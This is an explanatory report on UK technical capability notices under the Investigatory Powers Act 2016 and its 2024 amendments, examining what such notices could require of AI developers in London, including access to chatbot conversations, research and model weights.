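# UK technical capability notices and frontier AI developers in London

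## The Investigatory Powers Act and the AI developers in London

A technical capability notice is a secret order from a British minister, normally the Home Secretary, requiring a communications company to be able to assist with surveillance warrants and requests for data. The power comes from section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A notice in early 2025 led Apple to withdraw its strongest cloud encryption from British users, and in November 2026 a tribunal made the government admit that it had given Apple a notice. Nobody has publicly reported a notice to an AI developer. But several of the largest developers now have research staff in London, and they hold chatbot conversations, trained models and unpublished research that a government might want. What a notice could get from them depends partly on how the Act works and partly on what they keep in Britain.

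### Why Parliament passed the Act

In April 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU directive under which phone and internet companies kept records of their customers' communications. Parliament filled the gap that July with an emergency law, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, which was due to expire on 31 December 2016. Ministers promised a fuller law before then. Three reviews followed, according to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016 Explanatory Notes* (2016): one by David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, one by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and one by a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. All three concluded that the powers were essential. The Investigatory Powers Act became law on 29 November 2016.

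Most of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 was not new. Police and intelligence agencies could already intercept calls, collect phone records and hack devices, but under various statutes, many of which predated widespread use of the internet. The intelligence agencies had been gathering communications data in bulk under one section of a 1984 telecommunications law. The Act put these powers in one place. Its main additions were a requirement that a judge approve the most intrusive warrants, a single commissioner to oversee the system, and a power to make companies keep records of the internet services their customers connect to.

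Part 1 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* abolishes or restricts various general powers to obtain communications data, which means the who, when, where and how of a communication but not its content (section 1). Many public bodies have broad legal powers to demand information. The Home Office explains that they can no longer use those powers to take communications data from an operator without its consent, except for powers made for regulating such operators. Part 1 also makes it a crime to intercept communications intentionally without lawful authority.

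The Act has nine Parts.

| Part | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy duties; offences of unlawful interception and of unlawfully obtaining communications data | – |
| 2 | Interception: reading or listening to content | Secretary of State or Scottish Ministers, then a Judicial Commissioner |
| 3 | Obtaining communications data from an operator | An authorising official (see below) |
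| 4 | Notices requiring operators to retain communications data | Secretary of State, then a Judicial Commissioner |
| 5 | Equipment interference: hacking or otherwise interfering with devices | A minister for the intelligence services, a senior officer for the police, then a Judicial Commissioner |
| 6 | Bulk warrants for interception, communications data and equipment interference | Secretary of State, then a Judicial Commissioner |
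| 7 | Keeping and examining bulk personal datasets, most of whose subjects are of no interest to the agencies | Secretary of State, then a Judicial Commissioner |
| 8 | Oversight | – |
| 9 | Technical capability notices and national security notices, among other things; definitions | Secretary of State, then a Judicial Commissioner |

The bulk powers in Part 6 were the most disputed while the bill was in Parliament, because they let the agencies collect data before selecting what to examine. Anderson's second review covered only these powers and drew on 60 case studies from the agencies and interviews with 85 intelligence officials. He found that the powers were vital and that the alternatives, where there were any, were often slower or more dangerous.

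### Who asks, who signs and who checks

Only a few officials can apply for an interception warrant, including the heads of the intelligence agencies, the head of the National Crime Agency and the Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police. A minister must personally decide whether to issue it. The statute assigns the decision to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any of several cabinet ministers. In practice, the Home Secretary handles applications from the police and MI5, the domestic security service, and the Foreign Secretary handles those from the agencies that work abroad. The minister must find the warrant proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security or preventing serious crime.

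A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant takes effect only if the Commissioner approves it. This is known as the double lock. In urgent cases, the minister issues the warrant first, a Commissioner reviews it within days, and it lapses if the Commissioner refuses to approve it. If the target is a member of Parliament, the Prime Minister must also approve the warrant.

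Access to communications data follows a lighter procedure that involves no minister. Under the original Act, a designated senior officer in the body that wanted the data made most of these decisions. Regulations made in 2018 moved most police requests to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff, who are outside the requesting force.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads the Judicial Commissioners and inspects how the agencies and police have used the powers, a job that three separate sets of commissioners did before 2016. The Intelligence and Security Committee can refer matters to the Commissioner for investigation. A person who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears its cases partly in secret. The Act extended the Tribunal's remit and created a right of appeal from its decisions. The Technical Advisory Board, an expert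 body, has a role when a company contests a notice. A second expert body, the Technology Advisory Panel, came out of Anderson's second review and advises on the effects of changing technology.

Section 2 of the Act requires any authority, before issuing a warrant or giving a notice, to consider whether less intrusive means would do and to have regard to the public interest in the integrity and security of telecommunication systems. The second duty matters a good deal for an order that affects encryption, although "have regard to" leaves the minister free to decide that something else is more important.

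### Warrants and notices

A warrant authorises someone to obtain particular data. A technical capability notice places a standing duty on a company to be able to comply with warrants and data requests when they arrive, but does not itself authorise anyone to obtain data.

The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) covers four kinds of notice. A data retention notice requires an operator to keep communications data that it might otherwise delete. A technical capability notice requires it to keep or build the means to assist public authorities. A national security notice, under section 252, requires a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps that the minister considers necessary for national security. A notification notice, added in 2024 as section 258A, requires an operator to tell the government before it makes specified changes to its services. No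 operator has to retain data under the Act until it receives a retention notice, and public authorities still need a separate authorisation, under Part 3 or another law, to see the retained data.

Suppose Metropolitan Police detectives are investigating a kidnapping and find that a suspect uses a webmail account. They want to know who registered it, when the owner last logged in and from which internet address. All of that is communications data, so they apply for an authorisation under Part 3, and the email company hands over the records.

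Next they want to read the emails. That is content, and the fact that the messages are sitting on a server and no longer travelling makes no difference: the Home Office gives an email stored on a server as an example of what the Act counts as interception, and even an unsent draft qualifies. So the Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police applies for an interception warrant, the Home Secretary signs it, a Judicial Commissioner approves it and the police serve it on the company, which has a duty to help. (For stored messages there are other lawful routes, including an equipment interference warrant or a court order.)

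Suppose the company has encrypted the mailbox with a key that only the user holds. The warrant is valid, but the company has nothing readable to give. A technical capability notice addresses this situation in advance by requiring the company to maintain an ability to assist. The central question in the Apple dispute was how far that requirement can go, and whether it can force a company to undo encryption it has already sold to its customers. Complying with a notice does not itself disclose any emails, so the detectives would still need their warrant.

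All four kinds of notice bind telecommunications operators. The Act defines the term widely, roughly as anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK or controls a telecommunication system with a link to the country. Whether a company that runs a chatbot meets this definition is a separate legal question. The duty falls on a legal person, and with AI developers it is not always obvious which one.

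### The developers in London

Google DeepMind is by far the largest AI developer in London. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* put it at around 2,000 people in the UK in early 2026. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), a coming union ballot would cover 1,200 employees in London, while Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, gave roughly 1,000 and described them as staff in product-focused roles. These figures may well measure different groups, since a ballot covers a defined set of workers and not everyone on the payroll. The company's accounts have given no average headcount for years, according to FutureSearch's forecasting page *What will DeepMind Technologies Limited's reported average UK headcount for FY2027 be*, which estimates between 1,000 and 2,000 people.

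The reason for that gap in the accounts matters to anyone drafting a notice. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that DeepMind Technologies Limited is a private company, incorporated in September 2010, with its registered office in London. But DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* states that its workforce is directly employed by other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent. DeepMind also sells nothing to the public. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that its entire turnover of £1,325 million was payment from other group companies for research and development. Google LLC, the American company, is an intermediate parent of DeepMind and has promised in writing to keep it solvent.

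DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, does research for other companies in its group. People who use Gemini, Google's chatbot and family of models, are customers of Google. If the Home Secretary wanted the means to obtain Gemini conversations, a notice would more naturally go to whichever Google company runs the service than to DeepMind Technologies Limited. A notice to DeepMind would make much more sense if the Home Secretary were interested in research. This is an inference from the accounts; no official has said how the Home Office would choose.

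Google also has other staff in Britain, with 7,029 employees at its UK arm in 2024, down from 7,422, according to filings reported by City AM. In *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*, Alessi (2026) announced that the company plans to buy the building at 6 Pancras Square. But in August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Google had shifted its AI leadership from London to California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, as DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped back. A notice served in London would therefore probably go to someone in California.

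OpenAI is smaller in London but growing. In February 2026 it had about 30 researchers there and promised to make the city its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reported that the London team was contributing to Codex, the company's coding assistant, and to the model GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* quoted a company statement that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* put the total London staff at around 200 by April, a figure that includes engineering, customer support, policy and sales as well as research. The permanent office, in King's Cross, is due to open in 2027 with room for 544 people.

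Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, about 60 of them AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). It too has taken a bigger office, with room for up to 800 people. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) places the office in the Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross where Google DeepMind, Meta, the video company Synthesia and the self-driving company Wayve also have offices. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a London hub to work on language models and the infrastructure behind them.

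AI developers' computers in Britain are harder to count than their staff. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in September 2025. That month Microsoft said it would build a large AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex with the British company Nscale, and OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with Nscale to run its models on machines in Britain. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* gave energy costs and regulation as the reasons, and said that talks with Nscale were continuing. OpenAI's growth in London during 2026 was therefore in researchers and office space, while its main British computing project was on hold.

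### Model weights, and where they are

A large language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts what text should come next. The model weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. Almost everything the model has learned is in them. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing, but the result is a set of files that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips and software can run the model without paying for the training, and without the developer knowing or being able to switch it off.

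The code that trains and runs a model specifies how its weights combine, but someone who had only the code would have an untrained model that produces gibberish. Research notes record which methods and data worked and which did not. They could save a rival a great deal of time, but the rival would still have to train a model. User data, such as customers' conversations and account details, is stored in databases and logs separate from the weights. Someone who stole the weights would not get the conversations, except for fragments the model may have memorised if its developer trained it on such material.

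A government can use a model without possessing any of these, and the UK has arranged access to models without needing a technical capability notice. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, gets access mostly by agreement with the developers. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a partnership with the government that gives British scientists priority access to some of the company's systems. Fortune (2025) described the partnership as including joint research on making AI decisions safer and easier to interpret.

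It is harder to say where the weights are. On its careers page, Google DeepMind says it trains its models on Google's own infrastructure and deploys them through "the same global infrastructure", but it names no country. The statement does suggest that there are many copies, because every data centre that serves a model needs the weights in its chips' memory. If the data centre at Waltham Cross serves Gemini, then Gemini's weights are in Hertfordshire, but the building's existence does not show that it serves Gemini.

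An engineer in King's Cross can work on a machine in Iowa, so where the weights are stored does not determine whether staff in London can reach them. People who build key parts of a model must be able to run it, and probably to train versions of it. But running a model through internal tools does not require permission to download it, and developers have their own reasons to keep the two permissions separate. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it requires a second person's authorisation for access to its weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Under such controls, a researcher in London might be able to use a model but have no way to give anyone a copy on their own.

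## What a technical capability notice can require

A technical capability notice can impose only obligations listed in regulations from 2018, which concern intercepting communications, handing over communications data and interfering with equipment. Whether a minister could use a notice to gain access to a developer's chatbot conversations, or to the model weights its access controls protect, depends first on the wording of those regulations and of the statutory section that authorises them.

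### Section 253

Section 253 of the Act allows the Secretary of State to give a technical capability notice to a "relevant operator". This means a telecommunications operator, a postal operator, or a person proposing to become either. A company can therefore receive a notice before it has any customers.

The minister must consider the notice necessary to ensure that an operator can give the assistance that warrants and data requests may demand. The minister must also consider the conduct it requires proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision. A warrant, by contrast, has to be necessary for a purpose such as national security. A notice can be given before there is a suspect or an investigation.

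A minister can justify a technical capability notice only by the needs of interception warrants, equipment interference warrants, the bulk warrants in Part 6, or authorisations and notices for communications data under Part 3. Warrants under Part 7, which covers bulk personal datasets, cannot justify one.

Until 2024 a notice had to secure the recipient's own capability to assist. Parliament then added the words "or another relevant operator", so a minister can now give one company a notice to secure a different company's capability. This could matter in a group like Alphabet, where different companies employ the engineers, do the research and run the products. Both companies would still have to meet the Act's definition of an operator.

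Section 253 also gives examples of duties the regulations may impose: to provide facilities or services, to remove electronic protection, and others relating to equipment the operator owns or runs, the security of its services, and the handling or disclosure of information. Because these examples follow the words "among other things", a minister could add a new kind of obligation by regulations, without a new Act. The minister would have to consult the Technical Advisory Board and the companies the change would probably affect, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve it. Any addition must also be reasonable for the purpose of keeping it practicable for operators to assist with warrants and data requests.

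*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* currently list the obligations a notice can impose. A notice specifies which of these obligations apply, which services or systems they cover, and a reasonable period for each step. The obligations do not apply to a company whose only telecommunications service is part of its own banking, insurance, investment or other financial business. For example, they would not apply to a bank whose only such service is a messaging app for its customers.

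### The three Schedules

Each of the Regulations' three Schedules supports a different group of warrants or requests.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supports | Interception warrants, targeted and bulk | Requests for communications data, and bulk acquisition warrants | Equipment interference warrants, targeted and bulk |
| Time to deliver | One working day, unless the notice allows longer | Without undue delay, within a period that the notice sets or the parties agree | A period that the notice sets |
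| People covered at once | Up to 1 in 10,000 of the service's UK users | No figure | No figure |
| Operators serving 10,000 people or fewer | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Removing electronic protection | Yes, where reasonably practicable | Yes, where reasonably practicable | Yes, where reasonably practicable |
| Installing equipment that the government supplies | No | Yes | No |

Schedule 1 has the most exact requirements. Suppose an operator's notice imposes all of the Schedule 1 obligations, and the police serve a warrant for one customer's account. The operator must be able to start intercepting and to disclose what it obtains within 24 hours, excluding non-working days. It must capture everything the warrant covers, including secondary data (the technical and identifying information that accompanies a message). Where reasonably practicable, it must send this material to an agreed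 hand-over point in near real time and leave out anything the warrant does not cover. The interception system must be at least as reliable as the service it taps, and it must allow an audit to confirm that the operator intercepted the right communications.

Schedule 1 requires the operator to be able to do this simultaneously for 1 in 10,000 of the people in the UK to whom it provides the service, or for fewer if the notice specifies a smaller number. For a service with 20 million UK users, that is 2,000 people. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 3,058 approved targeted interception warrants in 2024 across all UK services. One warrant can cover several people, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a capacity of 2,000 for one service would still be well above present use. The Regulations give no separate figure for bulk interception.

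Small operators are exempt from some of these obligations. Under regulation 4, a minister cannot impose the interception or equipment interference obligations on an operator whose telecommunications service reaches 10,000 people or fewer, unless the operator intends to expand beyond that number. (The Home Office's guidance gives the limit as "fewer than 10,000", which wrongly leaves out an operator with exactly 10,000.) The communications data obligations have no such floor. Regulation 4 also does not restrict the count to people in the UK, as the 1-in-10,000 rule does. On its wording, a chatbot with 3,000 British users and several million elsewhere would be above the threshold, although the number of people whose communications it had to be able to intercept would be less than one. No sizeable AI developer could rely on this exemption.

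Schedule 2 deals with communications data. In the draft Regulations that ministers laid before Parliament, it sets no fixed deadline and no number of users. Unlike the other Schedules, it contains an obligation to install and maintain equipment that the government provides for obtaining or disclosing the data. Both Houses had to approve the draft before ministers could make the Regulations, and Schedule 1 and regulation 4 are the same in the draft and the final version.

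Schedule 3 is the least familiar of the three. The draft requires an operator to be able to help the authorities interfere with equipment "for the purpose of obtaining communications, equipment data or any other information". The Act defines equipment broadly, to include phones, laptops, servers, cars, cables and memory sticks. Equipment data is, roughly, technical data about how systems work, together with identifying details separable from the content of a message. An operator may have to send the authorities whatever data they need to carry out the interference, presumably including details such as the software version on a target's phone. "Any other information" is the broadest phrase in the Regulations, and an argument that a notice could help the government obtain model weights would probably start with it.

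All three Schedules require the operator to keep its surveillance work hidden from unauthorised people. They also require it to tell the government, within a reasonable time, about proposed changes to the services its notice covers and about the development of new telecommunications services or systems. The Home Office expects operators to tell it before they launch a new service, so that it can decide whether to extend the notice. An AI developer that released a new product every few weeks would therefore have a lot to report. The reporting duty comes from the technical capability notice itself and is separate from the notification notice that Parliament created in 2024.

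### Electronic protection

The three Schedules treat encryption in almost the same way. Where reasonably practicable, an operator must be able to disclose data in an intelligible form and to remove electronic protection "applied by or on behalf of" the operator. As an alternative to removing the protection itself, the operator can let the person with the warrant remove it. An agency might then decrypt the data itself, for instance with a key from the operator. The Regulations do not repeat the words "where reasonably practicable" for this alternative.

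Because of the phrase "by or on behalf of", a notice can require an operator to be able to remove only encryption that it applied itself or had someone else apply for it. Suppose the webmail company in the kidnapping case encrypts every mailbox on its servers and keeps the keys. A notice can require it to remain able to decrypt them. The same is true if it pays a contractor to do the encrypting, because the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* treats a contractor's work as done on the operator's behalf. If the suspect instead encrypts a file with a separate program and attaches it to an email, the company would have to hand over the file, but a notice could not require the company to be able to decrypt it.

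"Reasonably practicable" has no fixed meaning. The code of practice, which ministers must have regard to and courts may take into account, explains only that it depends on the circumstances and may differ between operators. Before giving a notice that obliges an operator to remove encryption, the minister must specifically consider whether the operator could technically do it and what it would cost.

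The dispute is about end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' own devices hold the keys. Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts data in cloud storage this way. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that the keys are generated and stored on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. Apple's software applies the encryption, so the words "applied by or on behalf of" probably cover it. But Apple cannot remove it from data that users have already stored without changing the product.

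Neither section 253 nor the Regulations mention end-to-end encryption, and their wording supports two readings. On the broad reading, the government can require a company to redesign its service so that the encryption can be removed. The Regulations oblige an operator to "provide and maintain" the ability to remove protection, and to modify or develop whatever systems it needs for interception. Those words would make little sense if an operator could avoid them by designing a service that it was unable to read. On the narrow reading, "where reasonably practicable" refers to the service as it exists. If a company has no key, removing the encryption is not practicable, and the duty to help with warrants does not extend to abandoning a security feature. The broad reading gives "reasonably practicable" little effect, since a company can nearly always rebuild a product given enough time and money,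 while the narrow reading allows any company to avoid the obligation by discarding its keys.

The Home Office's code says that the obligation "does not require the operator to remove encryption per se", only to maintain the capability to remove it when the operator receives a warrant. This is accurate, and it matters for ordinary encryption, because the data can stay encrypted against thieves and everyone else. But a company that sells end-to-end encryption promises its customers that it cannot read their data, and it cannot keep that promise while maintaining a capability to read it. If the broad reading is right, a notice could in effect forbid end-to-end encryption on a particular service.

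Campaigners object to the policy as well as the law. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* argues that any such notice, even one covering only some users, creates weak points that hackers can exploit and encourages other states to make similar demands. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, says notices let the government demand a "backdoor" to encrypted data. The case for the power is that, without it, a company's design decision could make a properly approved warrant useless. No court has yet chosen between the two readings. Claims by Apple and campaigners about the section 253 power are before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recorded that the parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

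Most chatbots do not raise the problem in this form, because the developer's servers normally have to process a user's message in readable form to answer it. The developer can therefore usually access any messages it keeps.

### Consultation and approval

Section 255 of the Act requires the minister to consult a company before giving it a notice. According to the code of practice, informal talks usually begin long before that. Officials, intelligence staff and the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government unit that supports interception, approach companies that are likely to receive notices. The formal consultation must cover the design of the system the company would build, and the company can use it to object to the cost or explain that something will not work.

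The minister must then take into account:

- the likely benefits of the notice
- the likely number of users of the service, if known
- whether the company can technically comply
- the likely cost
- any other effect on the company

The minister can count future benefits, so a service that few suspects use today may still qualify. If the company is based abroad, the minister may also consider whether complying would break its home country's law. The Act requires the minister to weigh these matters but does not specify how much each should count, so a notice can be lawful even if it is expensive and unpopular with the company.

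The Home Office expects to give notices only to operators that repeatedly have to act on warrants or data requests. A permanent system would be hard to justify for one warrant every few years, and the authorities can still serve a warrant on a company that has no notice. Where several companies help provide a service, the obligation should go to the one that can carry it out. This suggests that, for Gemini conversations, the Home Office would approach the Google company that runs the service before approaching DeepMind.

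If the minister decides to go ahead, a Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. The Commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, the procedure by which British courts check the decisions of public bodies. A court on judicial review ordinarily asks whether the minister acted within the law and reached a conclusion that was reasonably open, rather than what the court would have decided in the minister's place. Section 254 also requires the Commissioner to review the conclusions carefully enough to comply with the Act's general duties on privacy, which include regard for the security of telecommunication systems.

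A Judicial Commissioner who refuses to approve a notice must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide, unless that Commissioner made the refusal. There is no further appeal. Section 254 gives the company no right to address the Judicial Commissioner at this stage, so its objections reach the Commissioner only through the minister's papers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how rigorous this check is. Across all the powers in its 2024 statistics, IPCO recorded 13 refusals by Judicial Commissioners and 93 cases in which they asked the applicant for more information before deciding. A low refusal rate could mean that commissioners defer to ministers, or that officials withdraw or fix weak applications before a commissioner can reject them. These figures are also for warrants and other authorisations, which are much more routine than an order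 to redesign a product. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes how the Technology Advisory Panel briefed the commissioners on the technical detail and practical working of the notices they considered that year.

### Building the system

The notice goes to a person agreed on by the company and the Home Office, or to a senior executive if they haven't agreed on anyone. The company often has to build dedicated systems, so different parts of a notice can take effect at different times.

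Much of the burden of a notice is security work. A system that can copy customers' messages is an obvious target for spies and criminals, so the code of practice has a long chapter on protecting it. Staff who work with intercepted material need security vetting, and firewalls or similar measures must separate the systems that hold it from the company's ordinary business systems. The company must let the National Technical Assistance Centre inspect its arrangements, and a notice can require it to agree a schedule for installing software updates on the interception system. These requirements address part of the critics' argument about weak points, since they make it harder for an outsider to use the government's route into a service. But a company that previously had no way to read the data would still have a route to guard that did not exist before.

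### Referring a notice back

A company that objects can refer all or part of the notice back to the minister under section 257. It does not have to comply with the referred part until the review ends, but during the review it must not make changes that would weaken its ability to assist. It must also keep answering individual warrants and data requests as far as it already can.

The minister must consult the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner before deciding. The Board considers the technical requirements and what the notice would cost the company. Under section 257, the Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. This is a wider task than at the approval stage, where the Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion on proportionality under section 254. The company does have a right to be heard here, since the Board and the Commissioner must each let the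 company and the minister present evidence, and must send their conclusions to both.

The minister then revokes the notice, changes it or confirms it. The Board can only advise, and the minister may reject its report after considering it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has more power, because the minister cannot confirm or change the notice without the Commissioner's approval. The same judicial review principles apply to this approval as to the original approval.

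The whole process must finish within 180 days of the company referring its notice. Within that period, the minister must decide within 30 days of receiving both reports. The minister can extend the 30 days without anyone else's agreement in exceptional circumstances, such as a terrorist attack or a change of minister, but extending the 180 days requires the agreement of the company and a Judicial Commissioner.

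### Costs, changes and renewal

Section 249 requires the government to make an "appropriate contribution" to operators' costs of complying with the Act. The contribution must never be nil. It need not cover the full cost, and the minister determines the amount. A retention notice or a national security notice must state the level of contribution, but the section does not require this of a technical capability notice.

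The code of practice allows a company to claim for designing, buying, testing, running and closing an interception system, and for some overheads. The minister must agree the contribution before work starts and may insist on an audit. If the company later expands or alters its network for commercial reasons, it is expected to pay the capital costs itself. Section 249 covers the costs of complying but does not mention sales lost because customers no longer trust the product. For a company such as Apple, whose marketing relies on privacy, those lost sales could easily exceed the engineering costs.

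The minister must keep each notice under review and can vary or revoke it. A variation that adds requirements needs fresh approval from a Judicial Commissioner, while one that only removes them does not. The code misleadingly states that a minister may vary a technical capability notice only if the change is necessary in the interests of national security. Section 256 of the Act, which prevails over the code, applies that test to national security notices. A change to a technical capability notice must instead be necessary for securing the operator's capability to assist, which is easier to satisfy.

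The minister can revoke a notice and later give the same company another. The government could therefore return with a revised demand after announcing that it had dropped the original.

Since 2024, a notice has lapsed after two years unless the minister renews it or adds requirements to it. The minister can renew a notice only in its last 30 days, after consulting the company again, and must consider the notice still necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the renewal. The company can refer a renewed notice back for review, even if it accepted the original.

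### How many notices there are

The main official statistics do not include a count of technical capability notices. The table of warrants and authorisations in IPCO's report for 2024 has no row for them, although it gives exact figures for some very secret activities, including 27 bulk interception warrants and 29 bulk equipment interference warrants. IPCO says in general terms that statistics may be limited where it cannot give the context, particularly for the intelligence agencies, and that it tries to avoid misleading figures.

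Earlier reports show that ministers use the power. In its report for 2018, IPCO stated that Judicial Commissioners had approved "the notices in each case", in a passage about technical capability and national security notices. Its report for 2019 referred to notices of both kinds that Commissioners approved that year. These approvals came several years before the demand on Apple was first reported, so other companies have almost certainly received technical capability notices without the public learning of it.

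Freedom of information requests have not filled this gap in the public record. When someone asked the Home Office about the reported notice to Apple, it refused to confirm or deny that it held any information. The Information Commissioner, who rules on such refusals, upheld this one in February 2026 under an exemption for information about the security bodies (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). An AI developer's absence from the public record is therefore weak evidence that it has never received a notice.

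## What the 2024 amendments changed

In April 2024 Parliament amended the notices system through the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. Ministers wanted to prepare for multinational companies introducing technology that prevents lawful access to data, according to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: Response to consultation* (2025). Most of the Act came into force in October 2024. The changes to notices came into force on two dates because some had to wait until after a public consultation, as Jarvis (2024) announced in *Implementation of the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*.

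| | Before | After | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a telecommunications operator | Anyone who serves people in the UK, or who controls or provides a system that is partly in the UK or controlled from it | Also anyone who controls or provides a system wholly abroad that another person uses to serve people in the UK | 14 October 2024 |
| Whose capability a technical capability notice can secure | "The operator" that receives it | The operator that receives it "or another relevant operator" | 14 October 2024 |
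| How long a notice lasts | Until the minister revokes it | Two years, unless the minister renews it or adds requirements | 14 October 2024 |
| Deadline for reviewing a notice | None | 180 days, including 30 for the minister's decision | 20 June 2025 |
| Changes a company can make during a review | No specific limit | None that would reduce its ability to assist | 20 June 2025 |
| Warning the government of planned changes | Only if an existing notice required it | Also if the company has a notification notice | 20 June 2025 |

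Since June 2025 the government has also been able to go to court to enforce the duty to keep a notice secret. Previously, the Act provided for court enforcement only of the duty to comply with it.

### Operators abroad

The new part of the definition, section 261(10)(c), is aimed at companies that run systems for other companies. Suppose a Canadian company offers a messaging app to people in Britain, and the app runs on an American company's servers in Virginia. The Canadian company was already an operator under the 2016 wording because it serves people in Britain. The American company could have argued that its only customer was in Canada. Since October 2024 it has not been able to rely on that argument, because the Canadian company uses its system to serve people in Britain.

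The Home Office maintains that the 2024 Act only clarified the definition and did not expand it. That is hard to accept in the case of the company in Virginia, which was at best arguably an operator before the Act. Critics, however, have overstated the change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a policy group, wrote that any service used by people in the UK would "now" be covered even if its provider operated from abroad. But the 2016 wording already covered anyone offering a telecommunications service to people in the UK, wherever the provider was.

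The words "or another relevant operator" fit the wider definition and now let the minister give the American company a notice to ensure that the Canadian company can assist with warrants. However, Parliament did not add these words to the tests for varying and renewing a notice, which still refer only to the recipient's own capability. Read literally, the renewal test would prevent the minister from renewing a notice given to the American company solely to ensure the Canadian company's capability, so the minister would have to give a new one after two years. A court might read the test more generously because it requires that the notice is "still" necessary, which suggests that Parliament meant the original test to apply again.

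### Expiry and renewal

The two-year limit also applied to technical capability notices already in effect. Under *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional Provisions) Regulations 2024*, the two years for these notices began on 14 October 2024. The minister could renew them at any time during that period, not only in the last 30 days. Any of these notices still in force in December 2026 must therefore have gone to a Judicial Commissioner for approval since the change, either for renewal or for added requirements.

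Adding a requirement to a notice extends it for two years from the date it would otherwise have ended. If a minister gave a notice on 1 January 2027 and added a requirement that March, the notice would last until the end of 2030 without a renewal. The Judicial Commissioner who approved the addition would review whether the whole notice was proportionate, but would review necessity only for the new requirement.

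### Reviews and the freeze

As originally passed, section 257 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* set no deadline for reviewing a notice that a company had referred back to the minister. It said that the minister "may" vary, revoke or confirm the notice after hearing from the Technical Advisory Board and the Judicial Commissioner. Delay could easily suit the company, since it had nothing to build during the review and section 257 did not stop it from changing its product, even in ways that removed the access the government was trying to preserve.

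Section 18 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* changed "may" to "must" and allowed ministers to set deadlines by regulations. It also let the Commissioner set a deadline for evidence from the company and the minister, and the Commissioner and the Board can disregard anything that arrives later. In return, under section 257(3A), the company must not change a service covered by the notice in a way that would negatively affect its ability to assist with any warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act.

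Tom Tugendhat, then the security minister, called this clause essential when a Commons committee considered the bill (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 18*, 2024). The Home Office describes the freeze as keeping the status quo, so a company that could give lawful access before it received the notice must remain able to do so. The deadline now matters more to the company than to the government, because the freeze lasts as long as the review. Neither section 257 nor the 2025 regulations that set the 180-day limit specify what happens if the minister misses it.

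The 180 days also depend on how quickly the Technical Advisory Board works. The Home Office planned to cut the Board's minimum membership from 13 to seven, but kept it at 13 after a complaint that a smaller board might not manage its workload.

The freeze covers any change with a negative effect, however small. The *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* says companies can carry out routine security patches during a review, but section 257 contains no such exception. This usually won't matter, because fixing a bug does not make a company less able to answer a warrant. But the Act as worded would forbid a patch that closed the route through which the company helped the police, and a code of practice cannot override an Act.

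### Notification notices

Before 2024, a company had to warn the government about a new product or design only if it already had a notice that required this. Section 21 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added section 258A, which created a separate notice for such warnings. The recipient must tell the minister about specified changes "a reasonable time" before making them.

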